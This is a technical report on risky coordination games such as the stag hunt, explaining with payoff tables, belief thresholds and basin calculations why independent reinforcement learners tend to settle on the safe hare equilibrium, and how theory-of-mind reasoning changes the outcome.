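# Why independent learners fail to coordinate in risky coordination games

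## What are risky coordination games and independent learners?

In a risky coordination game, everyone does best if they all take a particular action, but anyone who takes it alone does badly. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Both hunters prefer sharing a stag to any other outcome. Independent learners, which are programs that each learn by trial and error from their own reward, often settle on hare anyway.

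The name "stag hunt" goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Rousseau imagines a party hunting a deer. Every hunter knows that he must keep to his post, but if a hare runs within reach of one of them, he chases it without scruple. Skyrms (2004) points out in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* that Rousseau doesn't say how much the hare or a share of the deer is worth, or how likely the hunt is to succeed. David Hume's two men rowing a boat face the same problem, since the boat moves if both row, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) adds the examples of workers whose effort counts only if enough of the team also works, and traders who carry goods to market without knowing whether anyone else will come.

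### Payoffs and equilibria

Four payoffs describe the two-player game. The letters for them are from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). The first payoff in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | h, h | g, c |
| **Hare** | c, g | m, m |

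Any payoffs with h > c ≥ m > g make the game a stag hunt. If c equals m, a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does. If c is larger than m, the hare hunter does better when the partner hunts stag because, as Skyrms explains it, nobody competes for the hare.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because each gets h and would get only c by switching alone. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because each gets m and would get only g by switching alone. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter could get m instead of g by switching, and the hare hunter could get h instead of c.

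In the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best action depends on what the partner does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this dependence as "the whole of the multi-agent problem".

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms uses a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. After each round, another follows with probability 0.6, so a match lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose the players can choose only between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. Over a match, two conditional cooperators get an average of 5 each and two defectors get 2.5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gets 4.5 and the cooperator 1.5. These payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g, so the repeated game is a stag hunt with conditional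 cooperation as stag, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

### The belief threshold

How sure of the partner does a player have to be before stag is worth the risk? Let p be the probability, in the player's own estimation, that the partner chooses stag. The two actions then have these expected payoffs:

- stag: p·h + (1 − p)·g
- hare: p·c + (1 − p)·m

Stag is the better choice when the first line exceeds the second. Moving the terms in p to one side and those in 1 − p to the other gives

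p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g),

and solving for p gives

p > (m − g) / (h − c + m − g) = p*.

A player who chooses hare when the partner chooses stag loses h − c, and a player who chooses stag when the partner chooses hare loses m − g. The belief threshold p* is the second loss divided by the sum of the two. A player who expects the partner to choose stag with probability exactly p* is indifferent between stag and hare, so there is a third Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise and choose stag with probability p*. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave this equilibrium out of their analysis because it is so unstable that the smallest change in either player's belief breaks the indifference.

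The rest of this report uses a family of games from Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments as its running example. In these games, h = 2, c = m = 1, and g varies, so the threshold simplifies to (1 − g)/(2 − g).

| g (stag alone) | p* | Average for stag, partner picks at random | Average for hare, partner picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −4 | 5/6 | −1 | 1 |

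The value of g does not affect the payoffs at either equilibrium. In every row of the table, two stag hunters get 2 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. Players receive g only when they fail to coordinate, which is not an equilibrium, yet g determines how sure a hunter must be that the partner will hunt stag before it is worth doing the same. This threshold is 50 or 83 per cent in some rows, but at g = 0.5 it is only 33 per cent.

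Van Damme and Carlsson describe the same trade-off as a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. If you refuse, you get $0 either way. So h is 10,000, g is −90,000, c and m are 0, and p* is 0.9, the same as in the running example at g = −8. They suspect that many people would hesitate to accept even if they could talk to the stranger first.

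### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked out a general theory of which equilibrium to expect when a game has more than one, and two of their criteria recur throughout the later literature. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a stag hunt, the stag equilibrium is always payoff-dominant because h is larger than m.

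Risk dominance compares how risky the equilibria are. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does best against a partner who plays each action with probability 1/2. Against this partner, stag earns (h + g)/2 on average and hare earns (c + m)/2, so hare does better when c + m > h + g, or equivalently m − g > h − c. Because p* = (m − g)/((m − g) + (h − c)), this condition is the same as p* > 1/2. Hare is therefore risk-dominant when p* is above 1/2, stag is risk-dominant when it is below, and neither is at exactly 1/2.

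Harsanyi and Selten's original definition gives the same result. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic equilibrium*, it selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. For the stag hunt, the products are (h − c)² and (m − g)². In the running example at g = −4, they are 1 and 25.

Van Damme also gives a geometric version, using a square with one player's belief on each axis, from 0 to 1. Stag is the best choice for both players in a corner of area (1 − p*)², and hare is best for both in the opposite corner, of area p*². At g = −4 these areas are 1/36 and 25/36. In the remaining 10/36, the players' best choices differ.

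One of the axioms behind risk dominance is that games with the same best replies get the same ranking, whatever their payoffs, so a single number, p*, can replace the four payoffs. Van Damme's own stag hunt has h = 4, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 2, which gives a p* of 2/3. Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma and the running example at g = −1 have the same p*. But p* leaves out how much is at stake. Moving from hare to stag is worth 1 to each player in the running example and 2.5 in the repeated dilemma, even though the threshold is the same.

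When payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree, Harsanyi and Selten choose payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on each other's rationality. Van Damme did not find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Their dispute is about what players who know the whole game should conclude, so it does not settle where trial and error will lead players who don't know the payoffs at the start.

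### Stag hunts that are not very risky

Papers on learning tend to call every stag hunt "risky" and every hare outcome "risk-dominant". The second label is often wrong. Peysakhovich and Lerer apply it to the hare equilibrium when they introduce the game, but in their family of payoffs it is correct only if g is below 0. In a footnote they also swap the labels, calling stag risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half. In Van Damme and Carlsson's version, hare yields x for certain, while stag yields 1 with a partner and 0 without. Here p* equals x, so if x is 0.2, stag is the better choice for any hunter who thinks the partner is more than 20% likely to come.

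Several recent test games have a threshold p* of exactly 1/2. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes a stag hunt with h = 5, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 2 as "high risk and high reward", but its p* is 2/(2 + 2), or 1/2. The game in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), with h = 4, g = 1, c = 3 and m = 2, is supposed to show "pure coordination under risk" and has the same threshold. So does the game in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), where the mixed equilibrium is at one half. Skyrms also makes a mistake on this point, in a model of mice that colonise haystacks. The founders of a colony play a stag hunt with h = 4, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 1, and Skyrms writes that the hare strategy will take over from an even split. With those payoffs, both strategies earn 2 on average at an even split, so neither has an advantage.

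A learner that reaches stag in a game with a threshold of 1/2 has not shown that it can overcome a pull towards hare, because hare has no higher expected payoff than stag against a partner that chooses at random.

### Independent learners

The hunters so far have known the payoffs and held explicit beliefs about each other. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards, requires neither. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two ways of applying it to a group. An independent learner learns only from its own actions and the rewards that follow. A joint action learner also observes the others' actions and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. In the stag hunt, the independent learner tracks two values, one for stag and one for hare, while the joint action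 learner tracks four.

In the independent approach, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call reactive training, an agent treats the other agents as part of its environment and optimises its own reward. (Amato (2024), *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "reactive" differently, for a policy that depends only on the latest observation.) The approach is popular because it is easy. Amato notes that any single-agent method can be used, with each agent learning separately.

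An independent learner ignores the fact that its partner is also learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* illustrates the problem by holding the partner's action fixed in a stag hunt. If the partner always chooses stag, the agent gets 4 for stag and 3 for hare. If the partner always chooses hare, the agent gets 1 for stag and 3 for hare. An independent learner proceeds as though it faced one unchanging problem of this kind, but its partner's learning keeps changing how often each set of rewards applies. The agent's rewards can also be uninformative. In the running example, hare gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does, so an agent that picks hare learns nothing about its partner's action.

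Claus and Boutilier, like Amato, study teams in which all agents receive one common reward. The stag hunt differs slightly because the two players receive equal rewards at both equilibria, but when their choices do not match, one receives g and the other c.

Two families of learning methods come up again and again. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, with some random exploration so that it goes on trying the other. In a game without changing circumstances the update is

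new estimate = old estimate + λ × (reward − old estimate),

where λ, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Say an agent values stag at 1 and λ is 0.1. If it hunts stag and the partner comes along, it receives 2 and the estimate rises to 1.1. If the partner stays away and g is −4, the estimate falls to 0.5.

A policy gradient method instead stores action probabilities, or the settings of a neural network that produces them, and adjusts them in the direction that raises expected reward. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, the agent's expected reward changes with its own probability of stag at the rate q(h − c) − (1 − q)(m − g), which is positive exactly when q is above p*. The threshold therefore also applies to an agent without beliefs, but it is compared with the partner's actual probability of choosing stag rather than the probability the agent expects.

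Agents of both kinds play the game thousands of times, but in Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix games the past affects their choices only through the learning rule. They do not choose strategies such as "hunt stag if you hunted stag last time".

Where a learning process ends usually depends on where it starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends at that equilibrium. A starting point may be a pair of beliefs, a pair of action probabilities or, in a large population, the share of stag hunters. Basins depend on both the game and the learning rule, so two learning rules can produce different basins in the same stag hunt.

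Many experiments use Markov games instead of a table of four payoffs. A Markov game lasts many steps. The players' actions change a shared state, and each player's reward at every step depends on that state and on what everyone does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use a Markov game as their example of "risky coordination". In such a game, "stag" is a policy, a rule for acting in every situation that may arise, rather than a single move. Many half-competent policies fall between hunting and not hunting, and they have payoffs of their own. Computing p* therefore requires deciding which policies count as stag and hare, then measuring what each earns against the other.

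## Why do independent learners drift to the safe equilibrium?

Two independent learners end up at hare because each one's best action depends on how often the other currently hunts stag. If both hunt stag too rarely, hare has the higher expected payoff, so both hunt stag less, which lowers stag's expected payoff further. If both hunt stag often enough, the same feedback moves them toward stag. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the pair's starting point and on p*, and partly on the learning rule. This section covers belief learning, policy gradient and Q-learning, using the running example with h = 2, c = m = 1 and varying g.

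### Belief learning

Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the drift with a simple learner. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. It then sees what its partner did and shifts its belief in that direction. If both beliefs start below p*, both agents hunt hare, each sees the other hunt hare, and both beliefs fall further. Neither agent then sees anything that could raise its belief again. If both beliefs start above p*, the same process keeps both agents hunting stag.

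They also write that a slight doubt about the partner is enough to make an agent choose the safe action, hare, but this is true only if p* is close to 1. At g = −1, hare is the better choice only if the agent thinks the chance that its partner will choose hare is above one third. For a doubt of 5% to be enough, g would have to be as low as −18.

If one belief starts above p* and the other below, the result depends on which belief crosses p* first, and so on how the agents update. In fictitious play, a classic update rule, an agent's belief is the share of past rounds in which its partner hunted stag, with a few imaginary rounds included to set the starting belief. For example, suppose g = −1, so p* is 2/3, and each agent starts with ten imaginary rounds. The partner hunted stag in nine of agent 1's rounds and five of agent 2's.

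| After round | Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Agent 1 hunts stag alone for four rounds. By then its belief has fallen below 2/3 and agent 2's has not yet risen above it, so both hunt hare from the fifth round on. Agent 1 started further from the threshold than agent 2 (0.23 against 0.17) but crossed it first, because beliefs near a high threshold fall faster than they rise. Observing a hare lowers a belief near p* in proportion to p*, and observing a stag raises it in proportion to 1 − p*, so at p* = 2/3 a hare moves the belief twice as far as a stag does.

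The sizes of the basins of attraction follow from this. (Basin sizes in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.) With n imaginary rounds, a belief p₁ above the threshold p* takes n(p₁ − p*)/p* rounds to fall to it, and a belief p₂ below takes n(p* − p₂)/(1 − p*) rounds to rise to it. The pair reaches stag if the second number is smaller. If all pairs of starting beliefs are equally likely and n is large, the share that reaches stag is (1 − p*)²/p* for any p* of at least 1/2. This share is one pair in 6 at g = −1 and one in 30 at g = −4.

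### Policy gradient

A policy gradient agent has no beliefs, but recall that it moves towards stag exactly when its partner hunts stag with a probability above p*. Let θ1 and θ2 be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 hunt stag. Written in terms of p*, the slope of agent 1's expected reward is

gradient for agent 1 = (h − c + m − g)(θ2 − p*).

Agent 2's gradient is the same with θ1 in place of θ2. Neither gradient depends on the agent's own probability.

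What happens if both agents follow these gradients exactly, in very small steps? Adding the two equations shows that the distance of θ1 + θ2 from 2p* grows in proportion to itself. Subtracting them shows that the gap between θ1 and θ2 shrinks at the same proportional rate. So the two agents become more alike while their average runs away from p*, up or down, faster and faster. The pair reaches stag only if

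θ1 + θ2 > 2p*.

The limits at 0 and 1 don't change this result. Agents on opposite sides of p* both move away from the limits, and once they are on the same side the outcome is fixed.

At g = −1, the sum has to exceed 1.33. A pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.5 succeeds. Agent 1 falls to about 0.83 while agent 2 climbs to 0.67, and then both rise. The belief learners started from the same numbers and ended up at hare, so the learning rule alone can determine the outcome. A pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.3 fails, because agent 1 falls below the threshold when agent 2 has climbed only to 0.38.

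If both starting probabilities are uniformly random, a start is a random point in a square with sides of length 1. For p* of at least 1/2, the successful starts fill a triangle in the stag corner whose two equal sides are 2(1 − p*) long, so the chance of reaching stag is

2(1 − p*)².

The chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is 22% at g = −1 and 5.6% at g = −4. When p* is below 1/2, the triangle is in the hare corner instead, and the chance is 1 − 2p*².

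Most real agents store a score for each action and convert the scores to probabilities. The factor θ(1 − θ) then enters the speed of learning twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion, so θ hardly changes when it is near 0 or 1. The boundary between the basins still runs through the point where both agents are at p*, but it bends. For g = −1, a numerical solution gives about 30% instead of 22%. If the factor enters only once, the result is 26%, and the equations are those of the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in populations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* presents these equations as the small-step limit of a simple reinforcement rule called cross-learning, and *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses the sizes of their basins to assess their average performance. The choice of rule changes the figure by only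 a few points, whereas moving g from −1 to −4 divides the 22% by four.

### Starting near one half

Uniformly random starts make calculation easy but overstate how well the learners do. A freshly initialised neural network usually gives both actions nearly the same probability, so θ1 and θ2 both start near 1/2 and their sum starts near 1. The condition θ1 + θ2 > 2p* then becomes p* < 1/2, the condition for stag to be risk-dominant, so risk dominance decides the outcome at the first update.

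At g = −1, when both agents choose stag with probability 1/2, each agent's gradient is 3 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −1/2, which pushes it toward hare. Even if the agents start anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their probabilities sum to at most 1.2, below the 1.33 needed, so the chance of reaching stag with exact gradients is zero rather than 22%. At g = 0, the gradient vanishes when both agents are at exactly 1/2, and small chance deviations determine which equilibrium they reach.

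Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, ran into this problem in games harder than those defined by a payoff table. In one, two agents must push a boulder together, and both lose reward if only one tries. In most of these games, the expected gradient at initialisation pointed away from the best outcome because untrained agents rarely cooperate by chance. They had to rescale some rewards before they could study the paper's actual subject, a different kind of failure.

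That failure comes from sampling, because a real agent estimates its gradient from a limited number of rounds. Corrado and Hanna's example is a game with h = 12, g = 0, c = 6 and m = 2, so p* is only 1/4 and stag is the better action against a random partner, with an average reward of 6 against 4 for hare. Suppose the agents play four rounds at random, and each happens to hunt stag exactly when the other hunts hare. Both then see a reward of 0 for stag and 6 for hare, and both move towards hare. Each agent has tried each action twice, as expected, but the combinations are unrepresentative. Two agents choosing at random mismatch in all four rounds one time in 16. Larger batches make such samples rarer, but they don't help when the true gradient points towards hare.

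### Q-learning and relative overgeneralisation

A Q-learner's value for stag tracks the average reward that stag has recently brought, and that average depends on how the partner explores. In the usual scheme, an agent makes a uniformly random move with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it values most. Half of the random moves are stag, so a partner that values stag most hunts it with probability 1 − ε/2. Stag stays the better action only if

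1 − ε/2 > p*,

or equivalently ε < 2(1 − p*). At g = −1 the limit on ε is 2/3, and at g = −4 it is 1/3. A pair that has already learned to hunt stag together will unlearn it if both explore more than that.

When p* is 1/2 or more, hare remains the better reply at any level of exploration. A partner that values hare most hunts stag with probability ε/2, which is never more than 1/2.

Training schedules often start with ε near 1 and lower it over time, which steers agents toward hare in a stag hunt. While both agents move at random at g = −1, stag averages 0.5 and hare 1, so both learn to value hare more. When ε then falls to 0.1, the partner hunts stag in only 5% of rounds and the average for stag drops to −0.85. Low exploration would have helped a pair already hunting stag to keep doing so, but these agents have settled on hare by the time ε is low.

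The result is much the same if agents use Boltzmann exploration, a softer rule in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its value. A temperature τ sets how random the choice is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the equation that a version of Q-learning with this rule follows in the small-step limit. One term raises the probability of the action with the higher payoff, another moves the policy towards an even split, and τ sets the balance between them. In the running example at g = −1, the equation has a resting point with mostly stag only if τ is below about 0.32. Above that, two identical learners have a single resting point, where they play hare more than half the time. As τ falls from a high value, the learners stay at that point as it moves towards hare, even after a resting point near stag has appeared.

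Averages also hide how little it can take to dislodge a pair. Take g = −4, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. When both agents prefer stag, its value settles around 1.7. One exploratory hare by the partner lowers this to 1.13, and a second in the next round lowers it to 0.62, below the value of hare. The agent now prefers hare, and its partner's value for stag begins to fall as well. (What such accidents do over very long runs, in both directions, is the subject of a later section.)

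This is an instance of relative overgeneralisation, in which a learner prefers an action that does well on average against exploring partners over the action that belongs to the best joint outcome. Stag is worth 2 when the partner also plays stag, but the learner keeps a single value for stag, which averages over the times the partner plays stag and the times it doesn't. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) likewise argues that averaging over a partner who might do anything favours the safe choice over the coordinated one.

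In the simple stag hunt, 0.5 is the correct average for stag against a random partner at g = −1, so the drift to the safe equilibrium isn't an estimation error. More rounds against that partner would confirm the same average. Storing a separate value for every combination of actions doesn't help much, because an agent that knows all four payoffs must still weight them by how often it expects the partner to hunt stag, which brings back the comparison with p*.

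Neural networks can also add a real estimation error. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines methods that combine values for each agent into a team value and train the network on stored experience. Each combination of actions therefore affects the training loss roughly in proportion to how often the agents tried it. Two agents that prefer hare and explore with ε = 0.1 hunt stag together in one round out of 400, so fitting that case poorly adds little to the loss. In these methods, the network ends up underestimating the value of the coordinated action.

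For two actions and a partner that moves at random, relative overgeneralisation towards hare occurs exactly when hare is risk-dominant. If the partner isn't random, hare can be risk-dominant without this overgeneralisation. At g = −4, for example, hare is strongly risk-dominant, yet a learner whose partner prefers stag and explores with ε = 0.1 correctly values stag at 1.7 and hare at 1.

### The 2021 theorem and its experiments

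Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a result about policy gradient in the stag hunt. They noted that Peysakhovich and Lerer had a similar theorem but had not analysed the dynamics of a particular learning algorithm. This report's h, c, g and m are a, b, c and d in the 2021 paper, which also defines ε as (a − b)/(d − c). This ε is unrelated to exploration. In this report's notation it is (h − c)/(m − g), so p* = 1/(1 + ε).

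Their Theorem 1 covers ε between 0 and 1, which means p* above 1/2, and uniformly random starting probabilities. It says that the chance of reaching stag is at most

(2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²).

This equals 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², or 1 − p*², where p*² is the chance that both agents start below the threshold p*. The theorem therefore rules out success only for pairs that start with both agents below p*.

That makes the bound correct but loose. The proof starts from the remark that both probabilities have to increase at the beginning, then bounds the chance that at least one of them does. In fact many pairs with one agent above p* and one below still fall to hare, as the pair at 0.9 and 0.3 did. The exact share for gradients taken directly on the probabilities is 2(1 − p*)². The difference matters most when the risk is high. For small ε the bound shrinks like 2ε, and the exact share like 2ε². Tang and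 colleagues conclude that a constant chance of success needs at least on the order of 1/ε random restarts, but the exact calculation puts the number on the order of 1/ε². (Their introduction speaks of an exponentially large number of exploration steps, which neither calculation supports.)

They then ran experiments with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They fixed a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 and tried four values of c, with 10 random seeds for each. With these payoffs, a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise.

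| Their c (g here) | p* | Theorem 1: chance of stag at most | Exact gradients, uniform starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues report that the runs rarely reached stag, and did so less often as c fell. The theory predicts the first finding, but these games hardly test it. Even in the mildest game, a pair's initial probabilities of playing stag must average more than 0.857 for the pair to reach stag. A PPO policy typically starts near 0.5, where stag earns −0.5 on average and hare earns 2. The trend across the four games is weaker evidence. If the true rate of reaching stag at c = −5 were 4.1%, ten runs would all miss it about two times in three, so ten runs per game are too few to show much about how such small rates change.

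Agents also failed to coordinate when they could react to each other. Tang and colleagues trained agents on a version with ten rounds per episode and c = −50, in which each agent saw both actions from the previous round. The agents stayed at hare throughout and earned a combined 20 points per episode, out of a possible 80. A policy trained with altered payoffs and then evaluated in the original game earned about 75, so the network was able to represent stag hunting.

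*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) maps the stag basin directly. Ordinary policy gradient, started from each point of a 21 × 21 grid of stag probabilities, reached stag from 27.0% of the 441 points. In separate tests, it reached stag in 27% of 100 random seeds and 31% of 80 seeds. The paper's plot shows a single curve between the two basins, as the theory predicts. Adding a term that accounts for the partner's learning moved the curve and enlarged the stag basin, as discussed in the section on remedies.

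This is better evidence than the PPO runs because it covers the whole range of starting points and a game in which both outcomes are common. It doesn't test the formula, though, because Shcherbinin and colleagues don't report the payoffs of their stag hunt, so we can't calculate p*. The 27% figure would fit a threshold near 2/3 for agents that store scores, but we can't rule out other payoffs.

### When independent learners do reach stag

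Independent learners don't always end up at hare, although Tang and colleagues come close to saying so in their abstract, where they write that standard policy gradient methods "always converge" to one inferior equilibrium in the games they study. Their theorem for the general stag hunt gives only an upper bound on how often learners reach stag. When p* is just above 1/2, that bound is close to 75%, and the exact share is close to 50%. The table below compares the rules for the running example.

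| g | p* | Belief learners that reach stag | Policy gradient pairs that reach stag | Policy gradient from 1/2 each | Q-learning: stag survives if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 83% | 78% | stag | always |
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | undecided | ε < 1 |
| −1 | 2/3 | 17% | 22% | hare | ε < 2/3 |
| −4 | 5/6 | 3% | 6% | hare | ε < 1/3 |

(The percentages assume uniformly random starting beliefs or probabilities, fictitious play for the belief learners, and gradients taken directly on the probabilities.)

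In the first row, learners drift towards stag. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows how strong this drift can be in a related coordination game. Both players get 3 at the better equilibrium, 1 at the worse one and nothing when they mismatch, so the threshold is 1/4. Two fictitious players start out believing that the partner is slightly more likely to choose the worse action, but both choose the better action in every round.

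Corrado and Hanna trained pairs of agents with a standard policy gradient method on all 21 structurally distinct two-action games in which the players agree on the best outcome, using 100 seeds for each. In 18 of the games, at least 95% of runs ended at the best outcome. Only two of those 18 have a worse equilibrium based on avoiding a penalty, so success in the other 16 is unsurprising. Runs in the remaining three games reached the best outcome less reliably. Corrado and Hanna attribute these failures to sampling error, since they had arranged the rewards so that the expected gradient initially pointed toward the best outcome. A method that coordinates which actions the agents try raised success rates by 10 to 20 percentage points in the study's harder games.

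In 2025, *Governing Strategic Dynamics* ran several learning methods on a stag hunt, 30 times each. A neural policy gradient method brought both players to stag in every run, but this is not a counterexample to the argument here, because p* in that game is exactly 1/2 and so there is no pull towards hare to overcome. With random starts, the calculations above predict stag in about half the runs. Fictitious play reached it in 47% and optimistic gradient descent in 60%, both well within the range expected by chance in 30 runs if the true rate is one half.

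The neural method reached stag in all 30 runs, which still needs an explanation because it would be very unlikely if each run had an even chance of ending there. The paper suggests that this particular stag hunt may have suited the method, which did not repeat its success in a second coordination game. The starting points may also have contributed. The neural method began from a standard network initialisation, whereas optimistic gradient descent began from policy parameters drawn at random around a common centre. At a threshold of 1/2, a small initial lean towards stag would be enough to take every run there. The same lean would make no difference at g = −1, where two agents that both start with a 0.55 probability of playing stag still end up at hare.

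## What did Yoshida, Dolan and Friston show in 2008?

The learners described so far respond to their partners' actions but do not represent their partners' goals. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) modelled how people represent each other's goals. The simulated players are given the value of every position from the start. In the experiment, Yoshida and colleagues fitted the model to the moves of six people who played a stag hunt with a computer. The paper contains no experiment on independent reinforcement learners, although papers on such learners cite it.

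The paper's main result is that selfish players can move from hunting hare to hunting stag by reasoning more deeply about each other. This depends on the players being able to watch each other move, which a payoff table doesn't capture.

### The model

The hunt takes place on a board. A joint state is a pair of positions, one for each player, and each player has a payoff ℓ for every joint state. The value v of a joint state is the payoff there plus everything the player expects to collect on later moves:

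v = ℓ + ℓP + ℓP² + …

Here P holds the probabilities of moving from each joint state to every other. Later payoffs count as much as early ones.

Players choose moves by a softmax rule, which works like the Boltzmann exploration of the previous section. The probability of a move is proportional to

P₀ × e^(λv),

where v is the value of the state it leads to and P₀ is the probability that a player with no goals would make it. P₀ also encodes the rules of the board, since a move through a wall has a P₀ of zero. The number λ sets how closely the player follows value. At λ = 1, the setting in the simulations, if two moves have the same P₀ and one leads to a state worth 1 more, the player is about 2.7 times as likely to make that move.

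The difficulty is that P includes the partner's moves. These depend on the partner's values, which depend on the first player's moves, and so on without end. Yoshida and colleagues cut the regress short by giving every policy an order, or sophistication level:

- An order-1 player treats the partner as moving without purpose, according to P₀.
- An order-2 player assumes that the partner is an order-1 player and responds to that.
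- An order-k player responds to a partner of order k − 1.

Players are equally selfish at every order. Only their forecast of the partner changes.

Yoshida and colleagues don't model how a player learns these values. They mention Q-learning as one possible way, but they compute the values directly from the payoffs. Their simulations therefore don't include the drift towards hare described in the previous section.

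### Working out the partner's order

A player does best by playing one order above the partner's. A player who doesn't know the partner's order must infer it from the partner's moves. Each candidate order assigns a probability to every move the partner has made, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence under that order. The player picks the order with the highest likelihood and plays one above it. The player thus treats the best guess as certain and assumes that the partner's order never changes.

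If both players did this, each could keep raising its order above the other's. Each player therefore assumes that its partner's order is at most K, and never plays above order K + 1. It cannot represent a partner of order higher than K.

Yoshida and colleagues simulated a pair with bounds of 4 and 3 for 128 moves, split into four trials. Both started at order 1. After about 20 moves, the player with the higher bound had worked out how sophisticated its partner was and was playing one order above it. They then tried to recover the two bounds from the moves alone. They compared 50 models, half with fixed orders and half with players who infer their partner's sophistication, and the correct model had a probability of 94.5%.

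This checks the method on data that the model itself generated. The method also has difficulty distinguishing high bounds. In the simulated hunt, the value functions from order 4 upwards are nearly identical, so players with different high bounds make nearly the same moves.

### Why higher orders reach stag

The simulated board is a row of 16 positions, with a hare fixed at position 4 and a stag fixed at position 12. A hunter is rewarded at the hare regardless of where the partner is, but at the stag only if both hunters are at or near it. Yoshida and colleagues gave both hunters the same order, from 1 to 4, spread their starting positions evenly over the board, and calculated where they would be after 128 moves. Low-order pairs gathered at the hare and high-order pairs at the stag.

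The value functions explain the difference. Order-1 hunters value the stag only while the partner is in the right place, because a partner without a purpose may wander off. High-order hunters value the stag wherever the partner is.

The same recursion would not help in a one-shot game. If p* is above 1/2 and an order-1 player faces a partner who picks at random, the chance that the partner picks stag is 1/2, below the threshold, so the order-1 player picks hare. An order-2 player expects hare and picks hare too, because m is larger than g, and every higher order does the same. By contrast, Krol and Krol (2010), in *Is Recursive Belief Inference the Engine of Mentalizing?*, illustrate recursion with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train, where another step of reasoning can change the station at which Holmes should get off.

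The recursion still fails when players choose by softmax. The table gives the probability of choosing stag in the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1) with λ = 1, when the recursion starts from a partner who chooses at random.

| Order | g = 0.5 (p* = 1/3) | g = 0 (p* = 1/2) | g = −1 (p* = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 58% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 59% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 22% |

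At g = −1, more sophisticated players hunt stag less often. A player at each order predicts that a player one order below will favour hare, and so favours hare more strongly.

On the board, the hunters take turns and see each other's positions. In the simplest game with this feature, one hunter makes a final choice and the other sees it before choosing. Take g = −4, where p* is 5/6. If the first hunter thinks that the second will pick at random, stag is worth −1 on average and hare is worth 1, so the first hunter picks hare. If the first hunter instead thinks that the second has goals, it expects the second to join a stag hunt, because joining gives the second hunter 2 and hare gives 1. Stag is then worth 2 to the first hunter and hare 1, so the first hunter picks stag. This one step of sophistication changes the choice from hare to stag at any p*, provided that h > c and h > m.

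On the 16-position board, each hunter can see the other approach the stag, but either can still turn back. That is probably why the stag draws hunters from gradually more of the board from one order to the next. Independent learners in a matrix game are much worse off because they choose at the same moment, and neither can show the other anything before the choice counts.

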